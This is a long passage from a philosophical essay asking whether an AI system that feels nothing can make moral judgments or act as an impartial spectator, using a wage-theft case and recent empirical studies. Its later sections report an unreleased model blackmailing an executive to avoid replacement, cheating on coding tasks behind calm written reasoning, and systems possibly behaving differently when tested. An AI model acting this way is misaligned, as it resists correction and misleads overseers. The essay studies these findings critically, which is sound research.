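Acting *from* a principle is harder, because something can behave as the principle requires for other reasons. Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and would abandon them if their party became strong enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say the trouble with such citizens is their unreliability, not their lack of feeling. Rawls needs a commitment that would survive a change in the balance of power. An experimenter could test a machine for this by simulating one vote in which it belongs to the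 majority and another in which it belongs to the minority, then checking whether it treats the other side the same way in both. This resembles Westermarck's substitution test, except that the experimenter can actually change the judge's position while keeping everything else the same. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that a sophisticated system might detect that it was being tested and behave differently.

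Moral judgment must take more than reliability. A pocket calculator gives the correct wage whichever party is in power, but it isn't committed to paying workers fairly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could say that the calculator doesn't understand any principle or apply one to new cases. That seems right, but it makes moral judgment depend on understanding, and Véliz denies that anything could understand injustice without having felt something. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention theories on which understanding a concept means being able to draw the right inferences with it. On such a theory, the labour office's program might understand what an injustice is even if it feels nothing.

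Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also have a quicker reply. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite their philosophical disagreements, so it can't include the controversial theory that desire requires feeling. This reply doesn't help us decide whether the program makes moral judgments, because a theory of judgment could be true even if reasonable people reject it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that this reply alone would be too easy, which is why they examine each power in detail.

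They need the second power because they want to show that a machine could be a person, with valid claims on the rest of us. One objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a thing that feels nothing, so it can't have a good of its own to pursue. They answer that other theories of welfare count achievement or knowledge as good in itself. But this dispute is about what we might owe to machines, and a judge doesn't need a claim on Ana or the foreman to judge between them.

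### Commitment instead of emotion

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, reaches a conclusion much like Véliz's without mentioning emotion. He argues that only an agent that takes on commitments can be morally responsible. Taking on commitments requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, as well as to observers, and the ability to regard its actions as its own. He says a thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, because the number means nothing to the thermometer. If the labour office's program cleared the foreman, Keshet would presumably say that it had malfunctioned, whereas a human officer who did the same would have been wrong.

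Keshet supports this by describing how language models work. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. One common method then picks the next piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same file might produce a different verdict on another run. Keshet attributes this variation to chance rather than choice. A model may also write that people ought to keep their promises, and later produce a justification for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

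Keshet's stated subject is responsibility, but he adds at the end that we shouldn't regard such systems as bearers of moral judgment either. That doesn't follow, as Ana's niece shows. Still, commitment matters to judgment apart from responsibility, because anyone who condemns the foreman is committed to treating like cases alike. If the program can't commit itself to anything, its verdicts lack the commitment that the stranger's have, whether or not she is angry.

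The random draw contributes little to this argument, because Keshet wouldn't agree that the program had committed itself even if the office had it always choose the most probable word. His description of the mechanism doesn't settle the matter either. A neuroscientist could describe the stranger's verdict as the firing of brain cells, with some chance involved, and the stranger would still have had her reasons. Keshet replies to a similar objection that the right inputs and outputs don't show that a system's states mean anything to it. He is right, but the system's use of probabilities doesn't rule out that they do.

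His example of the promises suggests a better test. We could confront the program with its two answers, as we did the foreman's brother, and see whether it revises one of them and sticks to the revision in later cases. A program that starts afresh with every file would fail, because it could not keep a commitment from one day to the next. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly say that a person has to persist through time, while a system might exist for only a few minutes. The office could partly fix this by giving the program a record of its past decisions. It is less clear whether a record would amount to a commitment, but people also keep commitments partly by remembering what they have said.

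### The wrong reasons, or none

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument against autonomous weapons in 2015 that also applies to machine judges. Their first objection is that nobody can turn moral judgment into a list of rules for a machine to follow. This objection was stronger when programmers had to write the rules. A language model picks up patterns from examples, much as Jonathan Dancy would expect a person to do, so nobody has to supply the list. But this makes it harder to find out which features of a case the system is responding to.

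Their second argument was that even a machine that always did the right thing wouldn't do it for the right reasons. They imagined a racist who joins the army in a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's race. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but sending him would still trouble us. A machine would have no reasons at all, and they thought this should trouble us in a similar way.

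The racist soldier does the right thing for a bad reason, but that doesn't make him a bad judge. He may know that the war is just and which targets are legitimate. His fault is that he doesn't fight for those reasons. So a machine could lack the motives of a good soldier, or a good labour officer, and still be able to judge. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that judging also means accepting a conclusion for the right reasons. That is more plausible, because if the program condemned the foreman only for his spelling, we wouldn't call that a moral judgment. But the reply doesn't rule out every machine, since another program might reach the same verdict because of the unpaid work.

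### Adam and the app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) objects to moral machines because he thinks ethics is personal in a way that science isn't. He takes this view from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will die, and the father's organs could save three people. If they continue it, his father will probably live another ten years in poor health. Adam downloads an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

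Most readers will agree with Sparrow that Adam has been shallow, but nobody would think less of Brian for using an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, whereas Adam's decision is his own to make. He adds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Ana might listen to a workmate who had once gone hungry rather than accuse a friend, but be unmoved by the same words from a machine.

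But if Adam had obeyed a panel of living ethicists just as thoughtlessly, he would have been equally shallow, and the ethicists would certainly have made moral judgments. So Adam's mistake doesn't show that the app makes no moral judgments. Like Peter Winch's argument about Captain Vere, Sparrow's view also fits first-person decisions best. The stranger on the bus isn't deciding how to live when she condemns the foreman, and anybody who knows the facts can judge him as well as she can. In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, a reply to Sparrow, Gogoshin (2023) agrees that ethics is complex and personal but remains cautiously optimistic about moral machines.

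### A verdict, or a report of other people's verdicts?

Adam's app raises another doubt, because it was designed to predict what experts would say. The labour office's program learned from what people have written, so perhaps "the foreman did wrong" means only that people would call what he did wrong. It would then be an inverted-commas judgment like those Hare described. Sparrow complains that engineers often treat ethics as whatever most people believe, although most people have sometimes been wrong, as they were about slavery.

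Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with an analogy in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. It would be an expert on people without knowing any mathematics. Similarly, a program that perfectly predicted moral opinions would approve of the foreman in a town where everyone thinks labourers are lucky to be paid.

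Researchers now distinguish moral *performance*, producing acceptable answers, from moral *competence*, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits the distinction to Haas and colleagues, who published a roadmap for evaluating language models the same year. They warn that a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which they call the "facsimile problem". Competence in this sense doesn't require feeling, and researchers can test for it without deciding whether the model has moral status or deserves blame.

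Most tests have measured performance. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a standard such as crowd or expert opinion. A system that only reported what people call wrong could do very well on those comparisons. Only 33 papers asked for any justification. According to *Position* (2026), even tests that look at justifications usually don't check whether the reasoning supports the verdict.

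In nearly all the papers, the researchers also picked out the morally relevant facts in advance. Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps. They first gave twelve published stories to six models and some members of the public. Another 590 people compared the answers on five skills, such as identifying what matters and noticing what information is missing. Every model did at least as well as the public on every skill. Kilov and colleagues then wrote twelve new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at finding what mattered.

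Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and recommends that sceptical readers try one. Trying one is a good way to form an impression, but a fluent report of other people's reasoning might give the same impression.

To tell a judgment from a report, we can change the case in ways that separate the moral facts from the usual opinions about them. The verdict should stay the same if the clerk rewrites Ana's file in cold official language without changing the facts, but it should change if he adds only that Ana had already been paid in cash. We could also check whether general principles carry over to particular cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which the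 values the models endorsed in general accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in their verdicts on cases, compared with between 17% and 38% in people. The models' principles had little to do with their verdicts, though the connection was also fairly weak in people.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to challenge each step of the reasoning with the standard critical questions for that type of argument, on the theory that an imitation will fail when someone questions a particular step. If the program compares the foreman to a thief, for example, the clerk can ask whether the cases differ in some way that matters. A good enough imitation might pass this test too. Researchers can also alter the internal states that seem to represent a reason in a model and see whether its conclusion changes. Howells-Whitaker and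 Lazar are hopeful about this method, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* says it can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important facts.

The strongest evidence that the program was making its own judgment would be disagreement with the people it learned from. Suppose it had learned only from the town where people laugh at labourers, and it pointed out that the same people would be furious if someone kept their own sons' wages. It couldn't be reporting the town's opinion of the foreman, though it might still be repeating its developer's. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the texts in which Anthropic describes its model Claude, observes that the company's judgments enter early, through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds. But Ana got many of her principles from her parents, and her judgments are still her own, partly because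 she can use those principles to criticise her parents. If the program could use its developer's principles to criticise its developer, and kept to that criticism in later cases, we would have little reason to call its verdict a report.

A sentimentalist could accept all of this and still say that the program makes no moral judgments, just as Michael Smith doubted that a blind woman with a perfect colour-detecting machine must have the concept of red. These tests can show that a verdict depends on what the foreman did rather than on what people think of him. Whether such a verdict counts as a moral judgment depends on which theory of moral judgment is correct.

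| Theory of moral judgment | What a judge needs | Could a system that feels nothing make one? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Smith | Sympathy with the people involved, or general rules that grew out of it | No. It could apply the rules, but only because others had felt sympathy |
| Westermarck | A tendency to feel disinterested approval or disapproval | No. It could use the word "wrong" as others do, but would have no such tendency to express |
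| Prinz | A disposition to feel emotions such as guilt and anger | No, however good its answers are |
| Nichols | A rule, and a feeling that makes the rule more than a convention | Only in part. It could follow the rule and learn from people that no authority can cancel it |
| Judgment as a belief that an act merits resentment | A belief about an emotion, which the judge needn't share | Yes, if it can have beliefs and understand what resentment is |
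| Hare | Acceptance of a prescription for every position, including one's own | Doubtful. If it wants nothing, it gives up nothing by accepting the prescription |
| Gibbard | A plan for what to do in various situations | Yes, if it can adopt a plan and keep to it |
| Joyce | A belief that the act is forbidden, and acceptance of a standard | Yes, if it can hold itself and others to the standard |
| Rationalism | Reasoning from the morally relevant facts | Yes, if the reasoning really produces the verdict |

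## Could a machine be an impartial spectator?

Ana might find the labour office's program useful even if its verdicts aren't genuine moral judgments. Just as a mirror can show her how she looks to other people without seeing anything itself, the program might help her see how her anger would look to Smith's impartial spectator, who knows the facts and has no stake in the case. Philosophers and engineers have proposed machines for this purpose, partly because they expect a machine to have no interests to protect and no emotions that could distort its view. Experimenters have begun to test whether language models fit this description.

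### Firth's ideal observer

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. His proposal does not require such an observer to exist. Firth gave the observer six characteristics.

| Characteristic | What it requires | In the wage case |
|---|---|---|
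| Omniscient | Knowing every fact that isn't itself a moral fact | The observer knows why the foreman kept the pay |
| Omnipercipient | Imagining all those facts vividly and at once | She pictures Ana's unpaid rent as clearly as the firm's accounts |
| Disinterested | Having no interest in particular people as such | She isn't out to help Ana because she is Ana |
| Dispassionate | Having no emotions towards particular people as such | She isn't jealous of the foreman |
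| Consistent | Reacting to the same act in the same way every time | She doesn't condemn him on Friday and excuse him on Tuesday |
| Otherwise normal | Resembling an ordinary person in all other respects | She has the ordinary human capacity for pity and anger |

None of these characteristics mentions right or wrong, so Firth's definition avoids the circle that threatened Smith's.

Firth's requirement that the observer be "dispassionate" rules out only emotions such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred, which a person feels towards someone because of who that person is. Ana's cousin may hate this particular foreman, but the stranger on the bus would be just as angry at any other foreman who kept a worker's pay, so she can be angry and still be dispassionate in Firth's sense. A machine that feels nothing easily meets this requirement, but it may not be "otherwise normal", which Firth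 also requires.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could have all of Firth's characteristics and still react differently. Knowing and imagining everything doesn't determine what a person cares about, because that also depends on upbringing. Brandt had studied Hopi ethics in Arizona, and he described elsewhere how Hopi children tied up captured birds and played with them so roughly that few survived. The adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual disagreement, such as whether birds feel pain, but found none that would explain why his reaction differed from theirs.

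On Firth's definition, an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. So if some ideal observers would condemn the foreman and others wouldn't, then he did not do wrong. Firth could accept this or try to exclude the observers who don't mind. But if he excluded them for being callous, the definition would be circular again. Anyone who builds an ideal observer faces the same problem. Two developers could give their programs the same facts about Ana's case, and no stake in it, and still get opposite verdicts because they had trained the programs on different texts.

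### Advice without passion

In "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an advisor based on Firth's observer. A user would tell the advisor which moral principles she accepts. It would then gather facts she has no time to look up and work out which option best fits her principles. Like Firth's observer, it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but Giubilini and Savulescu dropped Firth's claim that all ideal observers would agree. They thought the advisor could serve the useful functions of emotions and intuitions without the prejudices that come with them, and that it would support people's autonomy by working from their own values.

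Such an advisor could point out to the foreman's brother that what he said about his own client applies to Ana's wages too. But if the foreman gave it his ideal of self-reliance as a principle, it might tell him that he may keep the pay, and tell Ana that he may not. Each would get consistent advice, but they would have no common standpoint from which to settle their dispute. Hume and Smith wanted an impartial point of view largely to settle such disputes.

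Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, went further in defending machines without emotions. In "Machine Ethics" (2007), they argued that a machine has to take people's feelings into account but doesn't need feelings of its own. They thought lacking emotions could even be an advantage, because people sometimes get so carried away by emotion that they can't follow their principles.

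The Andersons add, in their contributions to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), that people have evolved to favour themselves and their own group. A machine can lack this bias, so it might behave better than most people and even set them an example. The Andersons collect cases in which ethicists agree about the right answer, identify the duties that conflict in each, and derive a principle that fits the answers. They have been developing a robot to look after elderly people. If a patient asks it for a fourth glass of wine, it has to weigh his freedom to choose against the harm the wine may do him. They don't want machines to act on their own where there is no agreement about what is right. They also deny that such machines are full ethical agents, and would blame the designers and builders for anything the machines did wrong.

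The Andersons are right that a robot has no relatives to favour. But a language model learns from text written by people, many of whom favoured their own relatives, countries and professions. The Andersons' method limits this danger by using examples that ethicists have considered carefully. Removing emotion would not be enough to make a machine impartial, since the brother is calm but still biased. An impartial design can also be fragile. Alan Winfield, a co-author of the same paper, reports that changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one.

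Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, considers using AI to supplement Smith's spectator. One person's imagined spectator knows only what that person knows, while a model can learn from the circumstances of many different societies. Tomczak suggests using the model for a second opinion, while the user remains responsible for the decision. But he doubts that following moral rules is enough for an impartial spectator, because it also has to understand emotions, "without which there cannot be true sympathy". He also warns that a model trained only on our own society may repeat and amplify our mistakes.

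A program might understand Ana's anger, in the sense of recognising that she is furious and why, without feeling anything. But Smith's spectator judges her anger by comparing it with the spectator's own feelings, and a program with no anger of its own has nothing to compare with Ana's. It could use a standard learned from what people write about one another's anger, but the sympathy behind that standard would belong to those people.

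### Paying to punish a stranger

Most of these proposals assume that a machine has nothing like emotions. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested whether language models would use something like emotion when they witnessed unfairness to others. They adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's punishment game. In each round, two players have earned 30 points together, and the first proposes how to divide them. He may offer an equal split or keep up to 20 points for himself. The witness has 10 points and can either accept the division or pay to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The second player gets the same amount either way. The computer sets the price of punishing, from 0 to 9 points. In the main study, each witness played 60 rounds, one for each combination of six divisions and ten prices. Witnesses rated how pleasant or unpleasant their emotion was, and how intense, before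 and after deciding.

The human witnesses were 1,159 adults, 1,017 in the main study and 142 in a follow-up. Liu and colleagues compared them with 4,068 "agents", each a language model instructed to play a person with a real participant's age, gender and personality scores. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each played 1,017 people. The researchers collected the models' answers in June and July 2025, and newer models have since superseded all four.

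The models generally reported stronger emotions than people did, and they punished more often. People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models mostly accepted equal splits but punished a 16–14 split nearly as often as a 20–10 split. Envy alone wouldn't explain this, because the first player has more points than the witness even when he shares equally.

| Witness | Correlation between unpleasant emotion and punishing | Effect of emotion | Effect of cost |
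|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | 0.57 | −0.23 |

The correlations cover unfair splits only and allow for differences in cost. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision and used it to estimate how strongly emotion and cost influenced each group's decisions to punish. A minus sign means that witnesses punished less as the cost rose. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. In people, emotion mattered less as punishment became more expensive, but in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 it mattered more. People and three of the models, but not GPT-3.5, also reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting a split.

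The models' weak response to cost is not surprising. People could exchange their points for a little money, while the points were worth nothing to the models. So the experiment can't show that a model would give up something it needed for the sake of a stranger.

In the follow-up study, Liu and colleagues left out the questions about emotion to see whether asking them affected punishment. Witnesses punished more when they had to report their emotions. This effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. Some of the human witnesses solved sums on an identical grid instead, and this didn't make them punish more, so the extra task wasn't responsible for the effect, at least in people.

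Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions may arise from an intermediate emotional state. I disagree with their claim that the follow-up rules out the possibility that the link between emotion and punishment comes only from patterns in the training text. In human writing, people who describe their anger at a cheat often go on to act on it. A model that has learned this pattern would be more likely to choose punishment after producing a very negative rating, even if it had nothing like anger beforehand. The follow-up shows only that asking the models to report an emotion changes their decisions. The models were also playing human characters, so the emotions they reported may be the characters' rather than their own.

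If the labour office's program worked like these models, it would be a harsh spectator. Taking all 16 points from someone who kept one point more than his fair share is an excess that Smith's spectator couldn't go along with. However, witnesses couldn't choose a smaller penalty, so we don't know whether the models would have done so if the game had let them.

### What happens when researchers amplify anger

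Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines activity inside a model instead of relying on what the model reports. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, including fear and pride. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. In one test, a user said he had taken a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level and changed nothing else in the message, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

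The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes, who already tended to spend heavily, to use a product more. It stayed active throughout the reasoning in which the model identified the request as harmful. This partly resembles the stranger's indignation, since the people at risk were strangers and the model had no money at stake. But the vectors also track the emotions of characters in stories the model is writing, so an active vector doesn't show whose anger it represents. It also doesn't show that the anger led the model to identify the harm. Researchers could test this by suppressing the vector and checking whether the model still objects to the request.

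Anthropic did amplify and weaken some vectors in a different scenario, to test whether they affected the model's behavior. The model, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that was never released, played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from the company's emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, which the released version rarely does. Amplifying the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and amplifying "calm" made it less common.

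Anger had a less consistent effect. Moderate amplification increased blackmail, but with strong amplification the model told the whole company about the affair, and so lost the secret it could have used to save itself. People also ruin their own plans when they are furious. Neither response was impartial, because the assistant was either trying to avoid being replaced or lashing out over it. The experiment shows that a state linked to anger can change a model's behavior, but it gives no reason to expect the change to be an improvement.

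Anthropic calls patterns of this sort "functional emotions", meaning internal states that influence behaviour in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not anything is felt. Neither study shows that a model feels anything. Liu and colleagues recorded ratings that models produced on request, and Anthropic says its findings leave the question open. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has since released newer models, which may differ.

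Still, given these results, we can't safely assume a program that feels nothing will be free of the influences Firth wanted to exclude. In some programming tasks, amplifying the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. If Ana reads a calm explanation of why her claim failed, she can't tell from its tone whether a functional emotion affected the verdict.

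### Adding an emotion to the story

A machine could have functional emotions and still be impartial, as Smith's spectator is. Researchers can test whether language models are impartial by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdicts change. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used this method, varying the emotions of the person whose conduct the model was judging. Its results are therefore not evidence about emotions in the model itself.

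Saim and Jiang took 4,678 situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones without broad agreement about the answer. They had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each situation, one with an added positive emotion and one with an added negative emotion. In one example, a parent who cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet feels relief in the first version and sadness in the second. Seven models then rated how acceptable the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7.

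Emotions changed the ratings of Qwen-3-8B, a small model, the most. On average, positive emotions raised its ratings by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The corresponding changes were only +0.12 and −0.24 for GPT-5.1, and −0.12 and −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. These averages are small partly because larger changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.1's changes had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so many of its individual ratings moved by half a point or more.

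A change in the rating isn't always a mistake. Some of the rewritten sentences said that a person acted *out of* an emotion, which gives the judge information about his motive. Smith would want to know whether the foreman kept Ana's pay out of fear or out of spite. Remorse tended to raise the models' ratings even though it is unpleasant, and many people would also think better of someone who regretted what he was doing.

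A second test makes the mistakes easier to identify. Saim and Jiang used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four, with two reasonable and two unreasonable claims in each group. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Her reason is their anniversary in one version, and in another it is that she cheated on him. The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims, so it shouldn't normally affect which ones are more reasonable. But when the emotion was negative, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims higher than the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 3% or 4% of the groups, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

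Four people also rated 100 of the forum situations. On average they found conduct slightly more acceptable with either kind of emotion, and only one of them followed the pattern that most of the models showed. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' weakness, but four people are too few to establish that. The comparison between models rests on more data and suggests that larger models are steadier. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash have since been superseded too, and their successors may be steadier still, but that needs testing.

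### Hard choices with the same answer

*Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025), a working paper from Harvard's Allen Lab, tested how AI models handle conflicts between values. In April 2025 the researchers gave scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B, all since superseded. Each model took the test 15 times, for 60 trials in total. In one scenario, the head of a global company can afford to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both. The models chose between the options on a sliding scale and rated how difficult the decision was.

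| What the choice involves | Average difficulty | First option | No decision | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moral value against an ordinary one, such as safety against profit | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Two moral values, such as safety against a clean environment | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Two ordinary values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

The models rated choosing between two moral values as about twice as difficult as choosing between safety and profit, but their answers were almost as uniform. They nearly always protected people from immediate danger. According to Hubbard and colleagues, people choose between two moral values more or less at random, so about half pick each option. The researchers compare the models' professed difficulty to crocodile tears. In *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, the Ash Center's press release about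 the study, Hubbard warns that a model may win people's trust by appearing to struggle with a question whose answer was predetermined.

That is a fair warning about how models present themselves, but the evidence for insincerity is weaker than the title suggests. Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people. Someone who has thought hard about safety and pollution may find the choice painful every time and still always choose safety. The models may also have preferred whichever option came first. When neither option had any moral importance, they picked the first 26 times and the second three times. Presenting the same options in both orders would show how much the order mattered.

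The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) suggests that current models may be following the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm. But pollution also harms people, so this law wouldn't determine what the head of the company should do. The models would also need a rule that immediate dangers come first.

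A judge can choose the same option every time and still be impartial, and Firth even required his observer to be consistent. The models were ranking one value above another, which every judge eventually has to do, rather than favouring one person over another, as the foreman's brother does. The agreement between four companies' models doesn't show that they have found the answer every ideal observer would give. Brandt thought that observers with different upbringings might disagree, and these models had similar upbringings, since their developers trained them on much the same kinds of text.

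### When the burglar is a best friend

The wage case calls for a different test, Westermarck's substitution test. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a similar experiment. Someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud, and the crime ranges from minor to very serious. The wrongdoer is a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The researchers asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?" The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

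The models answered that reporting was right in over 90% of cases on average, and their answers were much the same when they were asked whether they would report the crime themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half of the crimes. All three figures fell as the tie got closer, but the prediction about people fell much further than the others. For example, when the burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but predicted that people wouldn't do it, because of loyalty.

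Westermarck wanted to change the judge's relation to the parties. The judge in this experiment is the model, but the burglar is always the witness's friend and never the model's, even when the question is "Do you report it?" So although the models appear to pass fairly well, the experiment shows only what they think friends and relatives owe one another. A model could say that nobody has to report a sister for shoving someone in a corridor and still be impartial, as long as it said the same about everybody's sisters.

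The researchers worry that models which give loyalty so little weight will offer advice that feels detached from how people live, especially in cultures where family duties count for more. The worry is reasonable for the shove in the corridor but less convincing for the most serious assault, in which the victim has broken bones and needs hospital care. Many people who would protect a brother in that situation would admit that they ought to report him.

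### Giving the program a stake

The labour office could run a closer version of the substitution test on its own program. A clerk could take Ana's file and change only the names, so that the worker and the foreman seem to come from different countries, or swap their nationalities. He would have to run each version many times to allow for chance. If the program decided for the worker less often when she had a foreign name, it would be favouring one group, even though it belongs to neither. The children in blue and yellow teams showed a similar bias when they punished outsiders more harshly for the same selfish act.

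The clerk could also make the program an interested party. One file could contain a complaint against a building firm for withholding a week's wages, and another the same complaint against the company that developed the program. Or the clerk could add a note that the office will replace the program if it decides for the worker. The facts about the unpaid work are the same in every version, so the verdict should be too. A program that excused its developer but condemned the building firm would be partial, as the foreman's brother is, whether or not it wanted anything.

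Anthropic's blackmail scenario provides half of such a test, because the model plays an assistant that is about to lose its position. To complete the test, researchers would have to ask the model to judge both its own conduct and that of another assistant that blackmails an executive for the same reason. The model would fail if it condemned the other assistant's blackmail but defended its own. Blackmailing the executive wouldn't by itself show biased judgment, since people often do things they know are wrong.
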